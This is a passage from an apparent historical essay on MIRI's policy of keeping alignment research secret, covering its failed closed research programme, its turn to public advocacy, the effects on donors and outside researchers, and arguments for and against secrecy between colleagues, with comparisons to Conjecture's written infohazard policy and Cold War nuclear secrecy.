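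The second was infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory of how to reason when a reasoner cannot list every hypothesis about the world. A standard Bayesian reasoner spreads its confidence over a list of hypotheses and updates as evidence comes in. This can go badly wrong if the true hypothesis is not on the list, and a reasoner much smaller than the world cannot list every possibility.

Both works continued MIRI's older, open line of research into agents that are part of the world they reason about. One came from Kosoy, whom the policy did not directly affect. Hubinger, who had an exemption, published several papers and posts that year. The best public work of the closed period is therefore weak evidence of how well people did research under secrecy.

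In a 2021 comment, Taylor wrote that MIRI had produced far fewer good publications since 2017, and that she did not believe its private research was as good as its earlier public research. She said disillusionment might have made her exaggerate the change. One would expect fewer publications under a policy of not publishing. Her opinion of the private research carries less weight because MIRI did most of it after she left.

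### From closed research to public campaigning

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans while supporting Agent Foundations and what was left of the 2017 programme on a smaller scale. It also wrote extensively for the public about why it thought the situation was dire. In a 2024 strategy update, MIRI explained that in 2023 it had turned to policy and communications and made research a lower priority. Its leaders no longer expected the field to solve alignment in time. After ChatGPT's release, they had also found officials and the public more receptive to warnings than they had expected. One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was still what MIRI could do better than others.

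MIRI, which had stopped publishing most of its results, now depends on reaching as many people as possible. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller arguing that nobody should build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods. MIRI's governance team drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Late that year MIRI described itself as a communications team and a governance team, with a small amount of alignment research continuing in-house. For 2026, it advertised a fellowship of about eight weeks with the governance team, partly to find full-time staff.

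MIRI does not appear to have formally withdrawn the nondisclosure policy, but the policy now covers a much smaller part of its work. In 2023 a MIRI communications staff member wrote that "we were/are keeping our work secret on purpose", which suggests that some of the research was still closed. During the 2025 fundraiser, Duncan Sabien, another employee, used the past tense, saying that MIRI had adopted a closed-by-default stance "years ago" because it feared speeding up AI. He thought people made too much of the stance.

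MIRI also does not appear to have published the software or the theory from the 2017 programme. Some of the general thinking from those years did come out in essays. Kwa said he worried less about sharing most of his team's ideas once a year had passed without an impressive result. The programme is still known mainly from Soares's outline of its aims and his announcement that it had failed.

### Donors and outside researchers

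MIRI predicted in 2018 that secrecy would make its work harder for donors to judge, and it soon did. A reviewer who compares AI safety charities each year objected that donors cannot fund people just because they say they are doing good, since anyone could abuse that. A research group might publish nothing because its results are dangerous, but it might also have no results, enjoy believing it has exciting secrets, or be hiding something bad. The reviewer thought MIRI's staff were clearly clever and probably believed their work was important, but noted that talented, reclusive teams have spent years on pointless projects.

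The reviewer also complained that hiding the best work made the whole field look unproductive to possible recruits. A donor who cannot see the work has reason to worry both that MIRI has no good research and that it is hiding the field's best, though a commenter found it funny to hold both worries at once. Kosoy argued in defence that donors could keep judging MIRI by its public output and accept that some of their money would pay for work they never saw, much as some of it pays for management.

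That defence is stronger if MIRI has published enough work for people to judge. Another commenter recalled that Open Philanthropy had thought poorly of MIRI's research until it saw the logical induction paper, and then made a substantial grant. For the same reason, the commenter wanted MIRI to write up at least a few clear results over the following years.

MIRI's funding nonetheless held up. By December 2020 it had received $4.38 million that year from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from everyone else. It held no formal fundraiser that winter, and because of support in 2020 and 2021 it did not need one until 2025. More than two thirds of the 2020 total came from Open Philanthropy, so the figures show that MIRI could keep a few large backers, but not that ordinary donors were satisfied.

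During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, which aimed for $6 million, a reader asked for a list of its outputs and budgets, and suggested that withholding research might suit wealthy private donors but was a poor way to raise money from the public. Sabien answered that MIRI lacked such lists because it wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one exhaustively, not because it feared infohazards. Sabien added that donors who preferred to buy a specific, known product should give MIRI less money. By then, MIRI's preferred way of working made it as hard to judge as the 2018 policy did.

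Outside researchers had worried about repeating work they could not see. Nobody seems to have documented a case of this, and doing so would be hard because a researcher would have to learn what MIRI had done to discover the overlap. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* makes the broader complaint that, for some areas of research, nobody outside MIRI really knew what it had tried or whether it had worked. After 2020, this lack of information mattered more for MIRI's failures than for its successes. A published account of a dead end could have saved someone else a few years, and describing a method that does not work is usually less dangerous than describing one that does.

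Repeated work is not always wasted. In the discussion under Bensinger's 2018 link, John Maxwell mentioned a NASA practice in which three independent teams write the same software and the finished system uses the majority result, because the three teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. Separate alignment teams might catch each other's errors in the same way if they could compare results, but people outside MIRI could not compare their work with research they had not seen.

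Secrecy may also have put off recruits, as MIRI expected. Viktoriya listed the lack of published research first among the things a talented newcomer would notice about MIRI. Someone who replied to Hubinger's announcement had advised a friend looking for alignment jobs not to accept secrets lightly. The commenter warned that people who took on the wrong secret, at MIRI or in government, could become so afraid of letting something slip that talking to outsiders at all was too much effort. Neither comment shows how many good applicants MIRI lost.

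### Whether secrecy caused the failure

MIRI's research might have failed even if MIRI had shared it openly and received more criticism. The research was a long shot from the start, and most public attempts to replace gradient descent would fail too. MIRI's leaders were just as pessimistic about the alignment proposals that other groups were publishing, so they did not think openness was producing answers elsewhere.

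There is also nothing to compare the programme with, because MIRI did not run an open version alongside it, and its public research before 2017 differed in subject, methods and staff. Sabien counts the Agent Foundations work as a clear success and a research push in "2020/2021" as a good bet that produced essentially nothing. His dates may refer to a later effort. If he meant the 2017 programme, the contrast might suggest that secrecy hurt the research, but the difference could also be because the successful work was mathematics and the failure was a large, speculative project.

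The pandemic makes the last year harder to interpret. MIRI moved much of its staff out of Berkeley in March 2020, which must have interrupted the work. But MIRI also reported that researchers who lived and worked together in the countryside got faster feedback and changed direction more readily. It named the decision to abandon the 2017 programme as the biggest such change. The disruption may have helped MIRI recognise that the programme was already failing.

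Secrecy could still have contributed. Without it, outsiders might have found a flaw in the theory earlier, as Shlegeris later did for Kwa's team. If engineers could see only part of the design, they might also have missed problems that were obvious from the whole. Either problem would fit the first of Soares's three explanations, that the research was carried out badly. Outsiders cannot check any of the three while the work stays private.

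## Arguments for and against withholding research from colleagues

The history of MIRI's programme can't settle whether researchers should keep work from their own colleagues. People argued about this mostly in general terms, many of them in the comments under Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. Some commenters had done classified work, and others thought secrecy between colleagues made no sense.

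### The case for internal limits

The basic argument for withholding research is that a secret is safer when fewer people know it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows a secret has a 2% chance of leaking it, independently of everyone else. If 15 people know it, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.98^15, or about 26%. If four people know it, the chance is about 8%. Conjecture made the same calculation in its 2022 policy. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 21%.

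If the 15 people work in small teams, somebody will leak something just as often, because compartments don't make anyone more careful, but each leak will expose only one team's secret. The calculation also assumes that isolation leaves each person's 2% chance of leaking unchanged, but Conjecture's policy warns that people who feel stressed or isolated are more likely to breach secrecy. If isolation raised that chance to 7%, a secret held by four people would leak about 25% of the time, so the limits would have achieved almost nothing.

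One commenter suggested that an organisation should adopt secrecy rules early and fix their faults while little is at stake, because by the time it knows it has a dangerous secret, it may be too late to set them up safely. Another commenter, who had watched classified operations from nearby, wrote that a new system leaks until people have worked out its bugs. This is probably the best defence of MIRI's internal limits, since MIRI had no AGI to protect. But practising secrecy is worthwhile only if it doesn't slow the research too much, and an organisation could learn a good deal by trying strict rules on one project.

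Need-to-know rules are routine outside MIRI. A commenter familiar with classified work wrote that even members of a small group may be unable to discuss certain projects with each other, and that staff are not allowed to admit that some projects exist. Anyone unsure whether something is classified asks a superior. Ordinary companies similarly restrict access to future budgets, profit estimates and complaints made to the personnel department.

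Need-to-know rules need not imply that anyone is untrustworthy, though Taylor felt that the secrecy cast doubt on researchers' motives. One commenter explained that an organisation should ideally have trustworthy people and still limit the damage when one of them makes a mistake, since each has a low but real chance of making one. Another thought it hard to hire only people whom everyone in an organisation trusts. If engineers see only their own team's work, an engineer can be hired on the trust of a single researcher. The same commenter still leaned towards openness inside MIRI, where what people learned would depend on their time and interests. The hiring argument applies better to interns and support staff than to the researchers Taylor described, whom MIRI had already chosen for their judgement about AI.

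### What colleagues lose

Zack Davis, one of the commenters, accepted that MIRI should keep clever ideas about building AGI off the public internet, but thought that keeping them from colleagues "seems nuts". Davis argued that people at MIRI, who presumably understood how hard alignment was, needed to be as productive as possible to have an edge over everyone else, which meant talking to each other without first asking an authority for permission. Davis thought that sending information through a manager suited organisations whose staff would otherwise pursue their own interests, and had not expected MIRI to be one of them.

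After someone described standard practice in classified work, Davis conceded having commented out of frequent frustration with limits on speech, without much thought about organisational design. The point about productivity still holds. People who understand a danger can still be careless at a party, but their understanding makes their criticism more valuable. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* describes the obvious compromise, a central organisation where the best researchers work, "open on the inside, closed to the outside", and criticises MIRI for not living up to it.

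An executive who connects related projects can recover only some of what is lost. Twelve researchers, to take another invented number, form 66 possible pairs. The executive can hear about all 12 projects in 12 conversations, but then has to recognise which pairs have something useful to tell each other. Some links are easy to spot, such as two people using the same theorem, but others may depend on a detail that neither researcher thought worth mentioning. Two colleagues chatting over lunch might find such a link without looking for it, and Soares himself had once solved an old problem by accident while working on something else. The executive would also be the one person able to leak all the research.

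Secrecy also protects mistakes. *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023) argues that calling an idea an infohazard prevents its author from getting critical feedback, and that cynical people can use the label to gain power. It would allow the label only for an idea that meets four conditions:

- There is strong evidence that it advances capabilities by more than a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.
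- It works on real systems at scale.
- The field does not already know it.
- It has no particular value for safety.

MIRI's speculative work of 2017 could hardly have met the second condition. But a team that waits for an idea to work at scale will probably have told many people about it by then, so these conditions conflict with the argument for adopting rules early. Whether it is better to wait depends on how likely an untested idea is to turn out dangerous. Kwa came to think this less likely during his year at MIRI.

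### Whether secrecy slows the wrong people

A LessWrong commenter who had spent much of a career around people trying to keep secrets thought that MIRI's secrecy would hurt its allies more than its adversaries. The commenter argued that secrecy only affects how fast information spreads, because anything interesting enough to matter eventually leaks. Friendly researchers would hear MIRI's ideas late, in fragments and through rumour. A large company or government agency that learned of an idea could spread it internally very quickly, and would be better at hiding whatever it built on it. The small AI safety community would have given up its main advantage, the ability to absorb new ideas and change course quickly.

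The commenter was writing about secrecy towards outsiders, but the argument is stronger against secrecy between colleagues. A rival whose staff share ideas freely can develop a leaked idea faster than MIRI can if its own researchers keep ideas from each other. Someone replied that Apple keeps its products secret without obviously slowing itself down. The commenter answered that Apple's secrets have to last perhaps two or three years, and that a competitor's employee who steals one can't easily tell colleagues about it. A dangerous idea about AGI might have to stay secret for much longer, and whoever stole it would have little to fear from MIRI.

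This argument rests on professional experience, not measurements, and assumes that determined adversaries are looking. MIRI was more immediately worried that an idea would reach a company like OpenAI through friendly conversations. Internal limits might delay that by years, even if they could not stop a spy. The other side of the exchange made a similar point about outsiders in general, arguing that many capable researchers do not work for governments and that progress slows if they never hear the idea.

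### Taylor's alternative to the no-asking rule

Taylor accepted that some secrecy between coworkers could be reasonable, including about which secret projects existed. She objected that the no-asking rule hid only who was working on a secret project. She called the rule "strictly dominated" by an alternative that let people say they were on a secret project without saying which. Strict dominance means that the alternative gives a better result in all circumstances, so a single case where the no-asking rule does better would refute her claim.

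Declining to answer questions can itself reveal information. If a Haskell programmer and an optimization specialist both started declining questions in the same week, a colleague might guess that they were working together, and on what. Taylor had considered this kind of detective work and thought that anyone hoping to learn about AI would do better to read more papers. She was probably right about technical ideas, but the existence of a project can also attract attention. One commenter imagined an intelligence agency discovering that MIRI expected to build AGI within a year or two, then spying on it to get the details.

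That would be a far more alarming discovery than learning that a particular researcher had a secret. MIRI had also told the public in April 2017 that it was keeping new research private, so anyone who cared already knew that secret projects existed. The no-asking rule could hide only who worked on them. Taylor's claim is therefore too strong as logic but convincing as a practical judgement, because researchers gave up ordinary conversation to protect very little.

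MIRI could also have concealed which researchers had secret projects without forbidding questions, by letting anyone decline to answer for any reason. Suppose four of 12 researchers have secret projects and always decline, while four of the other eight also decline because they are busy or dislike discussing unfinished work. Someone who declines then has a 50% chance of having a secret project. This conceals the secret projects imperfectly, but it lets everyone who wants to discuss their work do so.

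A commenter noted, in favor of stricter silence, that working out exactly how much one may say takes effort, and that some researchers might prefer to say nothing about their work as a general principle. Taylor replied that the policy was mandatory. If she remembered correctly, that answers most of the objection, since one person's preference for silence is no reason to stop two others from talking. But the commenter had identified a real difficulty, which Kwa's team later ran into when it tried to separate its own ideas from Soares's. A simple rule has some value even when it forbids more than it needs to, and the simplest rule here would have been that nobody has to answer questions about their work.

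Taylor went further and inferred that a policy so badly suited to its stated purpose must have had another purpose, such as dominating people by isolating them from each other. She acknowledged that this might have come from people copying one another rather than from anyone's personal interest. The inference is weak because organisations often adopt clumsy rules in a hurry, and on Soares's account this one began as a minor remark about people's right to privacy.

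She was also unimpressed by the comparison with classified work, because many mainstream organisations act against their own missions. Her example was the COVID response, in which institutions banned tests and told people that masks did not work. A commenter objected that failures during the pandemic are weak evidence about whether secrecy works. They do show that a common practice can be bad, but not whether need-to-know rules are bad.

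### When the reasons for secrecy are secret

Taylor's complaint that secrecy hid the evidence that it was needed is harder to answer. Explaining honestly why an idea is dangerous may reveal the idea, but a refusal to explain looks the same whether or not there is a real secret, as Taylor had found with Soares.

A LessWrong writer described a researcher who was discussing secrecy with a friend and realised after ten minutes that secrecy concerns prevented him from giving his reasons. In biosecurity, a critic similarly complained that policy advocates who can't disclose their reasoning can't invite outsiders to examine it, which makes outsiders suspicious.

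Still, an organisation can justify a policy without revealing every secret it protects. MIRI's general case was public, and anyone could question Soares's comparison with probability theory or ask how often theoretical work has sped up engineering. An organisation can also release old secrets once the danger has passed and let people check whether its fears were reasonable. Taylor's argument therefore applies mainly to claims about particular ideas. It is also stronger against internal secrecy than against secrecy towards the public, because colleagues who know the field are best placed to check such claims without publishing anything.

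MIRI could have given a trusted reviewer access to its closed projects. The reviewer could have confirmed that the work existed, judged its quality, and told staff and donors whether the fear of leaks seemed reasonable. On the invented figures above, adding a fifth person to a secret held by four raises the chance of a leak only slightly, from about 8% to about 10%.

A reviewer could not have shown that an untested idea was dangerous, since even its inventors didn't know whether it was. If MIRI had chosen a reviewer who already shared its views, outsiders would have had reason to discount the verdict. A favourable verdict also would not have restored the conversations between colleagues that the limits prevented.

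Another suggestion was to let people keep secrets without expecting others to defer to them. A commenter in a discussion that called such people "sorcerers" proposed giving them secure positions while treating any opinion based on unshared work as unproven. The sorcerers could give indirect evidence of their abilities, for example through demonstrations. At MIRI, this would have let a researcher continue a closed project without requiring Taylor to accept anyone's private reasons for expecting AGI soon.

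### Secrecy in governments

The United States government is the usual model for need-to-know rules, but its history includes serious failures. *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards* describes how secrecy about nuclear weapons kept Truman and senior members of his administration unaware of how large the stockpile had become. Under Eisenhower, the air force's Strategic Air Command planned to use nearly all its weapons in a pre-emptive strike, although Eisenhower opposed using them first. By 1960 the arsenal had grown to about 18,000 weapons, far more than his strategy needed.

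The essay blames compartments that followed the boundaries between military services and agencies. Planners duplicated each other's work, overlooked many known effects of nuclear weapons, and had no war aims from which to work out how many weapons were enough. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found problems with plans to attack the enemy's weapons, but their analysis was easy to dismiss because Strategic Air Command did not share its intelligence with them.

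Rivalry between the services may explain some of this just as well as secrecy does. MIRI also had no weapons. It was tiny by comparison, and Soares could hear about every project, so its leaders were unlikely to lose track of what their staff were doing. The lesson about criticism does apply to MIRI. The essay recommends that people press their ideas within a secure community, because ideas that nobody criticizes are likely to be bad, and that the community define clearly what is secret. A large agency can often find several qualified critics inside one compartment, but a small institute that divides a dozen researchers into teams may leave each idea with only two or three.

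Secrecy has also accompanied great successes, such as the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. *Thoughts on the weapon of openness* considers the idea that secrecy is good tactics but bad strategy, because an open organisation that suddenly closes keeps its good habits for a while and becomes corrupt and inefficient only if the secrecy lasts. This would explain how the Manhattan Project could succeed in secret. Nonlinear, an organisation that helps start charitable projects, summarised the same argument but noted that it came without examples. It also asked why private companies that keep their product development secret don't decay in the same way, and suggested that the need to make a profit might prevent it. MIRI had neither the Manhattan Project's concrete goal nor a company's customers, so it needed critics more than they did.

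Commenters also disagreed about whether governments look after people who keep secrets. One assumed that military and intelligence organisations employ therapists with whom staff can discuss their projects, and thought it a flaw that MIRI's researchers had only a superior to talk to. Others replied that people can lose a security clearance over a mental health problem. A person who had done classified work at an American company had the strong impression that the security office would pass any report of mental or financial trouble to the military, which might then revoke the clearance. Some employees immediately lose their jobs when this happens, so staff have good reason to hide a problem until it becomes serious. The commenter had never seen such a case first-hand.

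### Conjecture's written policy

Conjecture is a closer comparison because it was also a small organisation working on alignment, and it wrote its rules down. Its *Information Hazard Policy* defines three levels of access. Secret projects may be known to named individuals, private projects to members of a looser group, and public projects to anyone. Each secret or private project has a document recording who has access and what they may say more widely. Under the policy, a coordinator has access to every project and settles doubtful cases.

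Conjecture's policy lets people on secret projects tell colleagues that they are on one, "but nothing more". Taylor proposed essentially this alternative, but Conjecture also preferred that staff not volunteer the fact, and that nobody without a need to know learn how many secret projects there were. Under the policy, staff should tell anyone who asks directly that an infohazard policy applies, and why. Written terms like these would probably have prevented some of the later disputes between Soares and the researchers who remembered his rules differently.

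Conjecture's rules still favour secrecy. Anyone can ask to start a project in secret, and the coordinator must justify a refusal. To publish a private project, all its members must agree, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders, who check whether the release is dangerous, must approve. No outsider has to check whether a secret project needed to be secret. The policy therefore addresses Taylor's complaint about asking colleagues much better than her complaint about hidden evidence.

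Conjecture also recognised the emotional strain of secrecy. It suggested, but did not guarantee, giving people some open work alongside their secret projects and adding a trusted supporter who would know a project only in outline. Two employees volunteered as confidants for anyone who did not want to approach the company's leaders. In the same document, Conjecture said that it should by default avoid employing people who struggle to keep secrets, which might discourage employees from admitting that they do, much as the clearance system does.

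The two organisations differed most in the kind of secret they had. Conjecture listed code and techniques for training neural networks faster, which a competitor could use at once, while MIRI was protecting early ideas whose uses, if any, were unknown. Conjecture designed its policy mainly to prevent accidental leaks and dealt with spies under separate security rules. MIRI's situation in 2017 was similar, which suggests that ordinary caution and clear written terms might have been enough.

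Secrecy would be easier to justify if experts could test the secret. If a large AI company found a weakness in a widely used method of encryption, it would have good reason to tell only a few of its staff, because criminals and foreign governments could use the weakness against systems already in operation. But cryptographers could check whether the weakness was real, and most of the danger would pass once people had replaced the vulnerable systems. There was no comparable test for MIRI's ideas, and no obvious date after which colleagues could safely discuss them.
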